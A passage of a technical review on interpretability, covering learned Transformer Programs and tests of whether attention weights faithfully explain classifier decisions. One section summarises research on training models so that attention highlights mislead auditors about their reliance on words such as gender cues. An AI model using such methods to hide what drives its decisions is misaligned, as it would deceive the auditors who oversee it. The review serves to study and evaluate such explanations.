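Friedman and colleagues tested the method on seven small algorithmic tasks, with inputs of up to 8 tokens, or 16 for tasks with brackets. On five of them, the best program got more than 99 per cent of output tokens right. The weakest result was 75.7 per cent, for listing the values in an input from most to least frequent. Standard transformers did better on most tasks, and the gap exceeded 50 points in the hardest setting, which had longer inputs and more symbols. On film reviews, the programs classified 77.9 per cent correctly, compared with 77.2 for a standard transformer. But a simple model that ignores word order scored 77.8, so this task provides little evidence about attention.

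Some of the failures occurred because gradient descent did not find a correct program that existed. For example, a two-layer program can reverse a sequence of any length. The first head finds the end, a feed-forward layer calculates the mirror position, and the second head copies the token from there. But a network trained from a random start on inputs of up to 16 tokens got only about 24 per cent of tokens right. Friedman and colleagues then set all the attention choices and the inputs to the feed-forward layer by hand, and trained the rest. Three runs reached 99.9, 99.9 and 80.8 per cent accuracy. When they also trained the second head's predicate matrix and kept the other hand-set choices fixed, accuracy fell to between 18.5 and 40.3 per cent.

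### Moving from Gumbel-softmax to sparsemax

Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, argued that Gumbel-softmax often settles on poor programs and does too little to make them sparse. Their "smooth transition" starts with Gumbel-softmax and ends with sparsemax applied to the same noisy scores, which they call Gumbel-sparsemax. In between, the network uses a mixture:

weights = (1 − s) × Gumbel-softmax + s × Gumbel-sparsemax, with s = (T₁ − T)/(T₁ − T₂)

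As the temperature falls from T₁ to T₂, s rises from 0 to 1. (An appendix to the paper gives the limits the other way round, with pure sparsemax at high temperatures, but this contradicts both the formula and the description in the main text.)

The earlier draw for the film review had noisy scores of 1.3 for "wonderful", 1.7 for "funny", −0.2 for "film" and −0.1 for "the". At T = 0.5, Gumbel-softmax gives weights of (0.300, 0.667, 0.015, 0.018) and Gumbel-sparsemax gives (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0). At T = 0.4, the top two scaled scores are exactly 1 apart, so Gumbel-sparsemax puts all the weight on "funny". A Gumbel-sparsemax draw can thus become fully discrete well before T reaches zero, but once it does, no gradient flows back through it to the scores.

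Lai-Dang and colleagues combined the transition with two other changes. They let a head blend its either-or rule with a graded score, and they gave numerical heads information about position. The table shows accuracy and program length for six of their tasks.

| Task | Original accuracy (%) | Adaptive accuracy (%) | Original lines | Adaptive lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double histogram | 66.78 | 91.81 | 586 | 513 |
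| Ranking by frequency | 76.44 | 80.80 | 1,334 | 894 |
| Sorting | 99.98 | 99.86 | 945 | 895 |
| Matching two types of bracket | 97.98 | 98.14 | 1,316 | 1,065 |
| Film reviews | 77.1 | 77.9 | 3,972 | 773 |
| Question types | 84.2 | 83.6 | 5,520 | 827 |

The programs are consistently shorter, but the evidence for higher accuracy is weaker. The largest accuracy gain is on double histogram, where the model outputs, for each value in the input, how many distinct values occur as often as that one. Friedman and colleagues had already reported 98.4 per cent on this task with the original method, so the baseline of 66.78 per cent looks like an unlucky or poorly tuned run.

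On the ranking task, Lai-Dang and colleagues also tested each change separately. The smooth transition alone cut the program from 1,334 to 920 lines but lowered accuracy from 76.44 to 73.61 per cent. Adding it to the other two changes raised accuracy from 78.62 to 80.80 per cent. The graded scores may also make the program less faithful to the model, because a small neural network sets how much of the graded score to mix in, and the paper doesn't explain how the extracted Python code reproduces that mixture. If the code leaves it out, the program only approximates the model.

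In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) tested the adaptive method on the ranking task. It averaged 64.98 per cent of tokens correct over five random seeds, compared with 81.78 per cent for the original method, and its best seed was worse than the original's worst. They used their own implementation and a different network size, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it suggests that the gain is fragile.

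### Accuracy on whole answers

Earlier work on Transformer Programs measured token accuracy, the share of output tokens that are correct. Lee and colleagues also measured sequence accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if every scored token is correct. They trained 2,160 models across nine tasks, 48 network sizes and five seeds. The first two columns of figures below are for the model they selected as best on each task. The third gives sequence accuracy after they tried changing the training data and the networks. These changes did not help on every task.

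| Task | Token accuracy (%) | Sequence accuracy (%) | Sequence accuracy after changes (%) | Did later checks find an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | No |
| Sorting | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | No |
| Reversal | 99.96 | 99.79 | 99.79 | Yes |
| Matching one type of bracket | 99.89 | 98.60 | 98.60 | Yes |
| Matching two types of bracket | 99.35 | 95.75 | 96.50 | Yes |
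| Double histogram | 98.41 | 97.45 | 100.00 | No |
| Ranking by frequency | 82.89 | 16.45 | 57.60 | Yes |
| Addition | 75.12 | 2.73 | 76.30 | Yes |
| Addition with hints | 91.52 | 39.66 | 84.22 | Yes |

The addition model got three quarters of its tokens right but fewer than 3 per cent of its sums. The task uses numbers of one or two digits, and each output has at most five scored tokens. If token errors were independent, about 24 per cent of the answers would have been fully correct. The token score also counts the filler after each answer, which is probably easier to predict than the digits.

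In one addition experiment, sequence accuracy rose from 2.73 to 58.48 per cent after Lee and colleagues changed the mix of problem lengths in the training data. They also used more examples and allowed each variable more possible values, so the mix of lengths may not account for the whole gain. The final addition program still makes errors, such as 19 + 22 = 31. The ranking figure of 57.60 is harder to interpret because it comes from the soft model and a test set with more ties.

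### The gap between the soft model and the program

Lee and colleagues evaluated the soft model, the hard model and the extracted program separately because their outputs may differ. In one addition run, the soft model reached a sequence accuracy of 90.50 per cent at epoch 71. The program they extracted from that checkpoint got 14.16 per cent of the sums right. The program's test ignored filler tokens, so it was, if anything, more lenient.

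If this 500-epoch run followed their usual schedule, the temperature T was still about 1.3 at epoch 71. At that temperature, an option that scores 2 points higher than its only alternative gets a weight of about 0.82 before noise, and the alternative gets 0.18. Extraction discards the 0.18, and does the same for hundreds of other choices at once. Later layers, which had adapted to the weighted mixtures, then receive inputs unlike those in training.

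Further annealing did not preserve the soft model's accuracy either. The run ended at 56.12 per cent accuracy, with T so low that the soft and hard models should have been almost identical. The later epochs therefore probably raised the program's accuracy from 14 to about 56 per cent while lowering the soft model's from 90 to about the same level.

Lee and colleagues trained models for the double histogram task from five random seeds, using examples chosen to include more repeated values. All five soft models exceeded 99.89 per cent accuracy at some point in training. The final programs scored 32.01, 92.10, 77.28, 96.90 and 100.00 per cent, so four of the five lost accuracy as their choices became discrete. The soft models' peak scores did not predict which seed would keep its accuracy.

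### What the extracted code revealed

A histogram program outputs how many times each value occurs in the input. One such program got every sampled test example right but failed on an input of seven copies of the number 4, where it output six at every position. Lee and colleagues found the error with a solver, which searches for inputs that violate a specification. From the code, they could see that the program counts the seven copies correctly, but its classifier has labels only for the numbers one to six. The labels come from the training data, which contained no example with a count of seven.

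They then ran a second model of the same size on all 335,922 possible inputs of one to seven values drawn from six symbols. It failed on 42, all containing a value that occurred six or seven times. A random sample of 2,000 inputs would miss all 42 about 78 per cent of the time. The missing label could not explain every failure, because the model had a label for six and still got some counts of six wrong.

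To fix the problem, Lee and colleagues retrained the whole network on data in which 45 per cent of the examples had high counts. With each of the five seeds, the retrained network answered all 335,922 inputs correctly. This proves correctness for these inputs but not for longer ones.

Given seven copies of 4, the repaired program answers seven because of a sum of counts rather than the count itself. The count of seven adds 8.8 points to the score for six and subtracts 7.0 from the score for seven. Another head adds the counts at all seven positions to get 49, and this total adds 192.6 points to the score for seven but only 102.8 to the score for six. Someone who read only the counting rule would therefore have a plausible but wrong explanation of the answer.

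The ranking programs are much harder to read. Lee and colleagues examined one from before their changes to the training data, with 2,145 lines of Python, and one from after, with 2,022 lines. Each has 96 attention heads and feed-forward layers. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct ranking is 4, 3, 1, but the first program returns 4, 4, 1. At the second output position, one head correctly counts four copies of 4, and the classifier then uses the count as follows.

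| Contribution to the score | Answer 3 (correct) | Answer 4 (chosen) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except this count | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| The count of 4 | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

Without the count, the program would have narrowly favoured the right answer. The second program returns 4, 1, 1 for a similar reason. It correctly counts two copies of 3, and that count lowers the score of 3 by 8.1 points and raises the score of 1 by 2.1.

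These breakdowns explain individual mistakes, but Lee and colleagues say they did not recover the full ranking algorithm from either program. The count may also feed into later operations, so removing its direct contribution to the score may not remove all of its influence. Friedman and colleagues had already suggested that a program for a complex task may be a collection of readable rules rather than one readable algorithm.

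Zhang, Bi and colleagues (*Weights to Code*, 2026) looked for shorter descriptions. Their network is similar to a Transformer Program but stores single numbers as its variables. They test whether each head follows a simple pattern, such as "copy the value one step back", and search for a short formula that fits each feed-forward part. The resulting code is concise but only approximates the network, whereas a Transformer Program reproduces the hard model exactly. A reader therefore has to check separately that the formulas match the network.

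### Choosing schedules, checkpoints and seeds

The annealing schedule has to leave enough time for exploration. Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, measured this in a network that describes a task as a series of discrete symbols and carries them out one by one. The task was to shift a sequence to the left. They trained every model for 100,000 steps and varied only how long the temperature took to fall.

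| Steps over which the temperature fell | Accuracy (average of three seeds) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00 |
| 5,000 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 |
| 20,000, 50,000 or 100,000 | 1.00 |

The models with the fastest schedule trained for another 99,000 steps after the temperature stopped falling, but never recovered. The number of steps needed will differ between tasks, so it makes sense to try increasingly long schedules until they stop helping. Macfarlane and colleagues also stopped lowering the temperature at T = 0.5 and kept the soft choices at test time, to avoid a mismatch between training and use. Their result therefore shows how to find a good soft model, but not how to make it discrete without losing accuracy.

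Raising the temperature again does not reliably fix a poor solution. When Lee and colleagues used three cycles of heating and cooling on the ranking task, average token accuracy fell from 81.78 to 55.38 per cent, although they had also changed the data.

Using discrete choices during training narrows the gap more directly. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) studied image classifiers in which training selects one of 16 logical operations, such as AND or OR, for each unit. In the usual method, each unit blends all 16 operations with a softmax during training and keeps only the one with the largest weight afterwards. This lowered accuracy by up to about 3 per cent, and the gap was larger in deeper networks. Adding Gumbel noise and a straight-through estimator shrank the gap by 98 per cent. The estimator uses the discrete choice in the forward pass and the gradients of the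 smooth blend in the backward pass. Temperatures between 0.1 and 1 worked best.

Yousefi and colleagues explain the benefit of the noise in terms of curvature. For one choice with scores z, the average loss under Gumbel noise is approximately

loss without noise + (π² / 12T²) × curvature

where the curvature is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the scaled scores, z/T. Training with noise therefore favours solutions where small changes to the scores do little harm, and these should survive rounding better. But the error in this approximation can grow as 1/T³, so the formula is least reliable at low temperatures, where it predicts the strongest effect. Transformer Programs also train with Gumbel noise and still show a large gap. One difference is that they run the blended choices forwards, so the straight-through step would be worth testing there.

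Another option is to make the layers discrete one at a time so that the remaining layers can adapt. *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (2026) made a similar measurement, inspired by *Mind the Gap*, on a six-layer image classifier. The gap shrank as more layers became discrete during training. However, fixing all six layers before the end of training did not give the best final accuracy, probably because the network had too little freedom to keep learning.

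Checkpoints should be chosen by the hard model's sequence accuracy, since that is the version people will use and read. Selecting the best soft checkpoint would have produced the addition program that scored 14 per cent. High soft accuracy is also not a reason to stop annealing, because Zhang and colleagues found that their networks could solve a task well before their structure had become fully discrete.

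The result from a single seed, or the best result from several, is weak evidence of a method's reliability. The repair worked for all five seeds on the histogram task but not on sorting. Lee and colleagues tried six mixtures of training examples for sorting in about 30 runs, and only one run sorted all 19,530 possible inputs correctly. Before the changes, the five sorting seeds had failed on an average of 11 inputs. The mixture that produced the successful run averaged 15 failures, and another averaged 230.

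Exhaustive checks are possible only because these tasks are tiny. For double histogram, the solver took about 100 minutes on seven-token inputs, including the start marker, and didn't finish within eight hours on eight-token inputs. Lee and colleagues then ran the program directly on all 279,936 eight-token inputs and found no errors.

Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, search directly for discrete programs instead of training a soft model first. The programs are written in a small language that describes what transformers can compute. The search makes random changes to a candidate program and usually keeps those that improve it. A separate tool then checks properties of the finished program, such as whether it accepts the same inputs as another program. Finding and checking a program took at most 300 seconds for each of their benchmarks,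 which include small tasks such as recognising balanced brackets. Nothing is lost in conversion because the program is discrete from the start, but the search has no gradient to guide it.

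## How can one test whether attention weights explain a decision faithfully?

Ordinary softmax attention, unlike the code of a Transformer Program, is not guaranteed to be faithful, so anyone who wants to read its weights as reasons has to check them against the network's behaviour. Several groups did this in 2019 and disagreed about the results. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that the dispute is mostly about simple text classifiers, in which a recurrent network reads the text in both directions and a single attention mechanism averages its hidden states.

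### Comparing the weights with importance scores

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a decision, they should agree with other measures of feature importance. They used two such measures. A word's leave-one-out score is the change in the output after deleting the word and running the network again. Its gradient score is the rate at which the output changes as the word's vector changes.

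In the film review, the four words have values of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the output is 0.611. Deleting one word and applying softmax to the other three gives these results:

| Deleted word | Its attention weight | Output without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.457 | 0.283 | −0.328 |
| funny | 0.307 | 0.660 | +0.049 |
| film | 0.152 | 0.721 | +0.110 |
| the | 0.084 | 0.667 | +0.056 |

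"Funny" has the second-highest weight, but deleting it changes the output least, because its value is close to the average of the other words' values. Jain and Wallace measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of word pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Here the attention weights and the sizes of the changes agree on four of the six pairs and disagree on two, so the correlation is 0.33.

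The gradient test gives a different result. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, so a small rise in the value of "funny" raises the output by 0.307 times as much. The gradient scores therefore equal the attention weights, and the correlation is 1. The two tests can disagree completely about the same weights, even in a network with no hidden mixing of words.

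The table below gives average correlations from Jain and Wallace's experiments. A range covers the two classes of a dataset.

| Task | Gradients, recurrent network | Leave-one-out, recurrent network | Gradients, no mixing between words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
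| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A correlation of 0.37 means that the two measures put roughly 68 per cent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The last column comes from a simpler network that processes each word separately before attention. Each gradient in that network contains the word's attention weight as a factor, so some of the agreement is built in. Still, the contrast supports Jain and Wallace's diagnosis that the recurrent network weakens the agreement by mixing information from different words. Meister and colleagues later found that attention weights correlate better with the importance of hidden states than with that of input words.

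Words that hardly matter can also lower the correlations. An average IMDB review has 179 words and so about 16,000 word pairs, most of which are unimportant words ranked in more or less arbitrary order. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this problem but replied that the same noise should weaken the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, yet on most datasets those two agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention.

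But gradient and leave-one-out scores can agree with each other and both be wrong. Suppose a classifier gives its highest output as soon as a review contains one word of praise. If a review contains both "wonderful" and "funny", slightly changing or deleting either word has no effect, so both words get scores of zero even though the decision depends entirely on them. A gradient also describes only tiny changes to a word's vector, most of which don't correspond to any real word. When the attention weights are held fixed, it leaves out any effect a word has by changing those weights. Jain and Wallace said that such scores are not "ground truth", and *Order in the Court* (2021) reports that explanation methods tend to disagree with one another. A low correlation between these scores and the attention weights is therefore a reason to doubt the weights as an explanation, but it can't prove them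 wrong.

### Deleting the rationale, or everything else

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two tests that need no second importance measure. ERASER is a collection of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. The tests apply to a rationale, the subset of words offered as the explanation, and use the probability that the model gives to its original answer:

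comprehensiveness = probability on the full text − probability without the rationale

sufficiency = probability on the full text − probability on the rationale alone

Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.90 that a review is positive, and the rationale is the words "wonderful" and "funny". Removing these two words lowers the probability to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. Keeping only these two words lowers it to 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

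Both scores depend on the length of the rationale. For example, a rationale containing the whole text always has a sufficiency of zero, the best possible score. To score attention weights, DeYoung and colleagues therefore selected a set number of the words with the highest weights. They took either as many words as people had marked on average in that dataset, or the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent in turn. The table shows averages over these five percentages for three of the datasets. The LIME method runs the model on many altered copies of a text and fits a simple model to the outputs.

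| Dataset and measure | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, comprehensiveness | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Film reviews, sufficiency | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| Checking claims, comprehensiveness | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| Checking claims, sufficiency | 0.122 | 0.136 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| Sentence pairs, comprehensiveness | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |
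| Sentence pairs, sufficiency | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

Attention had lower comprehensiveness than gradients and LIME on all seven datasets. It did reasonably well on film reviews, but it was hardly better than a random order for checking claims, and its sufficiency was worse than random on sentence pairs. On five of the seven datasets, however, attention agreed more closely than the other methods with the passages people had marked, as one would expect if its explanations are more plausible than faithful. LIME may have an advantage in the faithfulness tests because it learns from the same kind of altered text that they use.

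Redundant words can also make these tests misleading. If either "wonderful" or "funny" alone would be enough for a positive answer, the rationale "wonderful" scores near zero on comprehensiveness, even if the model uses the word.

### Why deleted words make strange inputs

The classifier learned from whole reviews, so nothing in its training determined how it should treat a fragment like "wonderful funny" or a review with words missing. When the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.35, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unfamiliar form of the remaining text. A high probability on a fragment can also mislead, because it may be an accident of how the network handles unfamiliar text.

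Deleting words to test an explanation can produce text unlike the model's training data, which researchers call the out-of-distribution problem. Replacing the words with a fixed symbol doesn't solve it unless the symbol was common in training. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that the altered texts should resemble those the model was trained on.

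Another remedy, described in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021), is to repeatedly mask the supposedly important words and retrain the model, so that masked texts are no longer unlike its training data. The drawback is that the retrained model may rely on different words than the original did. If "funny" predicts the label as well as "wonderful" does, a network trained without "wonderful" will learn to use "funny" and lose no accuracy, even if the original network relied on "wonderful".

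Deletion also treats every word in the rationale alike, whatever its score. *Noiser* (2025) addresses this with softer versions of the two ERASER measures, which randomly mask parts of each word's vector in proportion to the word's importance. This tests the whole set of scores rather than a list of top words, but a partly masked vector may be just as unlike the network's training data as a text with words deleted.

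### Setting attention weights to zero

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed hidden states at the attention layer without changing the text. They set selected attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and ran the final classification step again. Rescaling is meant to avoid unusual inputs. If we set the weight of "wonderful" in the film review to zero without rescaling, the output falls from 0.611 to 0.153, partly because the remaining weights sum to only 0.543. With rescaling, the output falls to 0.283.

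This test is deliberately lenient. A network passes if its attention weights rank the hidden states correctly, whatever those states contain. Serrano and Smith tested classifiers with five or ten classes on questions from Yahoo Answers and on reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp.

The first test compared removing the item with the highest weight to removing another item at random. In networks that attend over sentences, removing the top item changed the decision and removing the random item did not in 8 to 12 per cent of cases. The reverse happened in 1 to 3 per cent, so the highest weight does carry information about importance. But in 84 to 90 per cent of cases neither removal changed the decision, perhaps because several sentences each contained enough evidence.

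Serrano and Smith removed items from highest attention weight to lowest until the decision changed, and compared this with other orders. If attention identifies what the decision depends on, few removals should be needed. Ordering by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight often took fewer. In each of the 16 networks that mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In networks that attended over hundreds of words, a large fraction of the words often had to be removed before the decision changed, so even the gradient order didn't give a short list of reasons.

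The amount of mixing before attention made a large difference. Decisions changed sooner when each hidden state could draw on only a few neighbouring words, and sooner still with no mixing. Without mixing, attention was about as good a guide as gradients, or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe indicator.

### Different weights, same output

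In their best-known experiment, Jain and Wallace looked for other attention weights that would have produced the same decision. In one negative film review, the network gave a high weight to "waste". They found a very different set of weights that emphasised "was" and left the output at 0.01. They argued that highlighting either word is misleading, since the two could not both be mainly responsible for the decision.

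The four-word review has the same property. Weights of (0.222, 0.778, 0, 0) give the same output, 0.611, as the original softmax weights, although "funny" now has more than three quarters of the total weight.

For each text, Jain and Wallace searched for the attention weights that differed most from the original ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights with no overlap. Values close to the maximum were common. Randomly shuffling the weights also changed the output little in many texts, even when one word had a high weight. The main exception was hospital notes of patients the model classified as diabetic. A few words probably decide those cases, and moving attention away from them changed the output.

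Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to this experiment. Jain and Wallace had set the weights directly for each text, whereas in a real network the attention mechanism computes them with parameters trained together with the rest of the model. The search was also easy. A two-class classifier reduces the whole text to one number, so a review of 179 words has 179 weights to adjust and only two constraints, that the weights sum to one and that the classifier's output stay the same.

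Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network to match the first network's outputs while making its attention weights as different as possible. On IMDB, the second network's weights differed from the original's by an average distance of 0.615, and its F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) was 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. This confirmed that networks with very different attention can make nearly the same decisions. But for the same distance between weights, the outputs changed more than in Jain and Wallace's search, so that search had overestimated how freely the weights can change.

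To measure how much attention weights vary when nobody tries to make them differ, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks from different random starting points. The weights were stable on a set of short film-review sentences. On hospital notes of patients without diabetes, they varied so much that the differences Jain and Wallace had found there look less striking.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replaced learned attention with equal weights for every word. On two news datasets, F1 fell by less than 0.01, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. On a diabetes dataset it fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706. The news datasets are a poor test of whether attention explains decisions, because if a network hardly needs attention, changing the weights will hardly affect its decisions.

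Their last test used attention weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights show which words matter, they should help this network too. The table gives the network's F1 scores.

| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short review sentences | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
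| Weights from the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from the misleading network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original network's weights beat equal weights on every task, and the misleading weights did much worse on all but one, so learned attention is not arbitrary. But the test measures whether the weights point to words that help predict the label, not whether the original network relied on those words, so weights could score well without explaining that network's decisions faithfully.

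### Training a network to show misleading weights

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, considered someone who wants to hide what a model uses. They chose a set of words in advance, such as "she" and "Mr", and added a penalty to the training error:

penalty = −λ log(1 − total attention weight on the chosen words)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is 0.69λ when the chosen words hold half of the attention and 0.01λ when they hold one per cent. The network can therefore reduce this penalty by moving attention off these words while still using them.

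One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, after Pruthi and colleagues had removed some of the data to make gender a useful clue. In another, they attached an irrelevant Wikipedia sentence to each film review and penalised attention on the review itself. The table compares ordinary training with training at λ = 0.1. For BERT, a transformer with 144 attention heads, the figures are for the head that gives the chosen words the most attention.

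| Network and task | Accuracy without the chosen words (%) | Ordinary training: accuracy (%) | Ordinary training: attention on chosen words (%) | With penalty: accuracy (%) | With penalty: attention on chosen words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, occupation | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 96.4 | 0.08 |
| Recurrent, film reviews | 49.1 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 60.6 | 0.04 |
| BERT, occupation | 95.0 | 97.2 | 99.7 | 97.1 | below 0.001 |
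| BERT, film reviews | 50.4 | 90.8 | 96.2 | 90.7 | below 0.01 |

Only the smaller network on film reviews lost much accuracy. In the other rows, attention on the chosen words fell almost to zero, but accuracy stayed well above what the networks achieved without those words, so the networks must still have been using them.

Pruthi and colleagues found two ways a model can use words that get almost no attention. A recurrent network moves the information from those words to neighbouring hidden states before attention applies. On a task where pronouns alone determined the label, the researchers set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero after training, and the network still got over 99 per cent of cases right. A simpler network that could not move information made the pronouns' vectors longer instead, which offset their small weights. For example, a weight of 0.01 on a value of 50 adds as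 much to the weighted average as a weight of 0.5 on a value of 1.

The manipulated weights also misled people. Three graduate students read biographies with the attention weights highlighted and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said yes for 66 per cent of predictions with the ordinary weights and for none with the manipulated ones, although both networks relied on gender. They rated the manipulated highlighting 2.67 out of 4 for how well it captured the factors behind the predictions, close to the 3.00 for ordinary attention. Weights from Wiegreffe and Pinter's method got 1.00, because they usually put all the attention on one uninformative word.

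The experiment means that an auditor can't rely on attention weights without knowing how the developer trained the model. It doesn't establish that ordinary training produces misleading weights.

### What must an explanation do?

Much of the disagreement comes from different standards. Jain and Wallace required attention weights to be exclusive, meaning that they don't explain an output if very different weights would also produce it. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention may be one explanation among several. They argued that if a plausible account is enough, exclusivity is irrelevant and the right test is to ask people. But they accepted Jain and Wallace's standard for anyone who wants to know how the inputs led to the prediction, and they warned such readers against treating attention as the "one true, faithful interpretation". The two papers therefore disagree less about faithfulness,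 in this report's sense, than their titles suggest.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) find a similar problem in the tests themselves. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, they prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.90 that "The film is not boring, and it is funny" is positive, and we compare two one-word rationales.

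| Rationale | Probability without it | Probability on it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| funny | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

"Not" is the better rationale by comprehensiveness and "funny" by sufficiency. Both measurements are correct, because comprehensiveness tests whether the decision depends on a word, while sufficiency tests whether the word would be enough by itself. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general demand for faithfulness doesn't specify which of these a highlighted word should mean. The choice has to depend on how the explanation will be used. For example, American lenders who refuse credit must give all their principal reasons. If an applicant had two problems and either would have led to refusal, naming one would pass a sufficiency test. A comprehensiveness test would reveal the omission, because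 removing the named problem would not change the refusal.

Despite these criticisms, *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) still describes the two ERASER measures as widely recognised to be reliable. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, calls the consistency between faithfulness measures questionable. It cites evidence that explanations that score best on how many words must be removed to change a decision can score worst on sufficiency. Different calculations can also share a name. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), comprehensiveness counts changed predictions, so a fall in the predicted class's probability from 0.90 to 0.55 in a two-class task would not count.

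Researchers have become more cautious about attention itself. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined why language models sometimes use a word that the prompt forbids. Attention to the forbidden word was almost the same when the model failed (0.011) as when it succeeded (0.012), and the paper treats attention weights as a sign of where information is routed rather than of what the model uses. Kadem and Zheng recommend using attention patterns to form hypotheses, then testing them by intervening on the network, for instance by switching off a head. They add that redundancy complicates this test too, since another head may do the same job as the one switched off.

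## Do sparse attention weights show which words drove a decision?

A word can influence the output even when sparsemax gives the hidden state at that word a weight of 0. Suppose a review consists of two words, "wonderful film", and each of its two hidden states is the average of both word vectors. If sparsemax gives the hidden state at "wonderful" a weight of 1 and the one at "film" a weight of 0, the output is the first hidden state, and half of that comes from "film". The two words therefore have equal influence, and weights of (0, 1) would have produced the same output.

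Hidden states usually hold more of their own word than this. Let m be the share of each hidden state that comes from the other word, and let p be the attention weight on the first hidden state. The influence of the first word on the output is then

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)m

and the second word has the rest.

| Share from the other word, m | Attention weights | Influence of "wonderful" | Influence of "film" |
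|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.7 | 0.3 |

With these weights, an attention weight of zero means zero influence only if the hidden states don't mix words at all. At m = 0.4, attending to a single hidden state splits the influence 60–40, which is more even than the 70–30 split in the last row, where the weights are dense but the hidden states don't mix words.

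Experiments on the hidden states would miss the problem, because changing the second hidden state has no effect on the output, just as its weight of zero suggests. Finding the problem requires changing the words themselves.

How much this matters depends on how much trained networks mix information from different words, and on whether sparse attention changes the amount of mixing. Two studies of trained text classifiers, published a year apart, reached opposite conclusions about whether sparse attention helps explain decisions.

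### Can a reader guess the decision from the selected words?

In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) treat an explanation as a message. A classifier labels a text, an explainer picks some words from it, and a "layperson" who sees only those words guesses the classifier's label. The communication success rate is the share of texts for which the guess matches the classifier's label, whether or not that label is correct.

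In the main experiments, the layperson was a linear model that ignores word order. Treviso and Martins chose a simple model because a powerful one might guess well even from a bad explanation. For SNLI, where the task is to decide how a hypothesis relates to a premise, the layperson read the whole hypothesis but received only selected words from the premise.

The experiments used recurrent classifiers with softmax, 1.5-entmax and sparsemax attention on five datasets. Replacing softmax with sparsemax changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point on each. Some messages contained a fixed number of top-ranked words: four for SNLI, five for short review sentences and ten for the others. "Selective" messages contained every word with a nonzero weight. The erasure method repeatedly blanks out the word with the most attention and reruns the classifier. The table gives success rates in per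 cent.

| Classifier's attention | Words in the message | Short review sentences | IMDB | News topics | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Random | 69.41 | 67.30 | 92.38 | 58.27 | 75.83 |
| Softmax | Top gradients | 79.35 | 86.30 | 96.49 | 70.54 | 76.74 |
| Softmax | Erasure | 80.12 | 92.17 | 97.31 | 78.72 | 77.88 |
| Softmax | Top weights | 84.18 | 93.06 | 97.59 | 81.00 | 78.66 |
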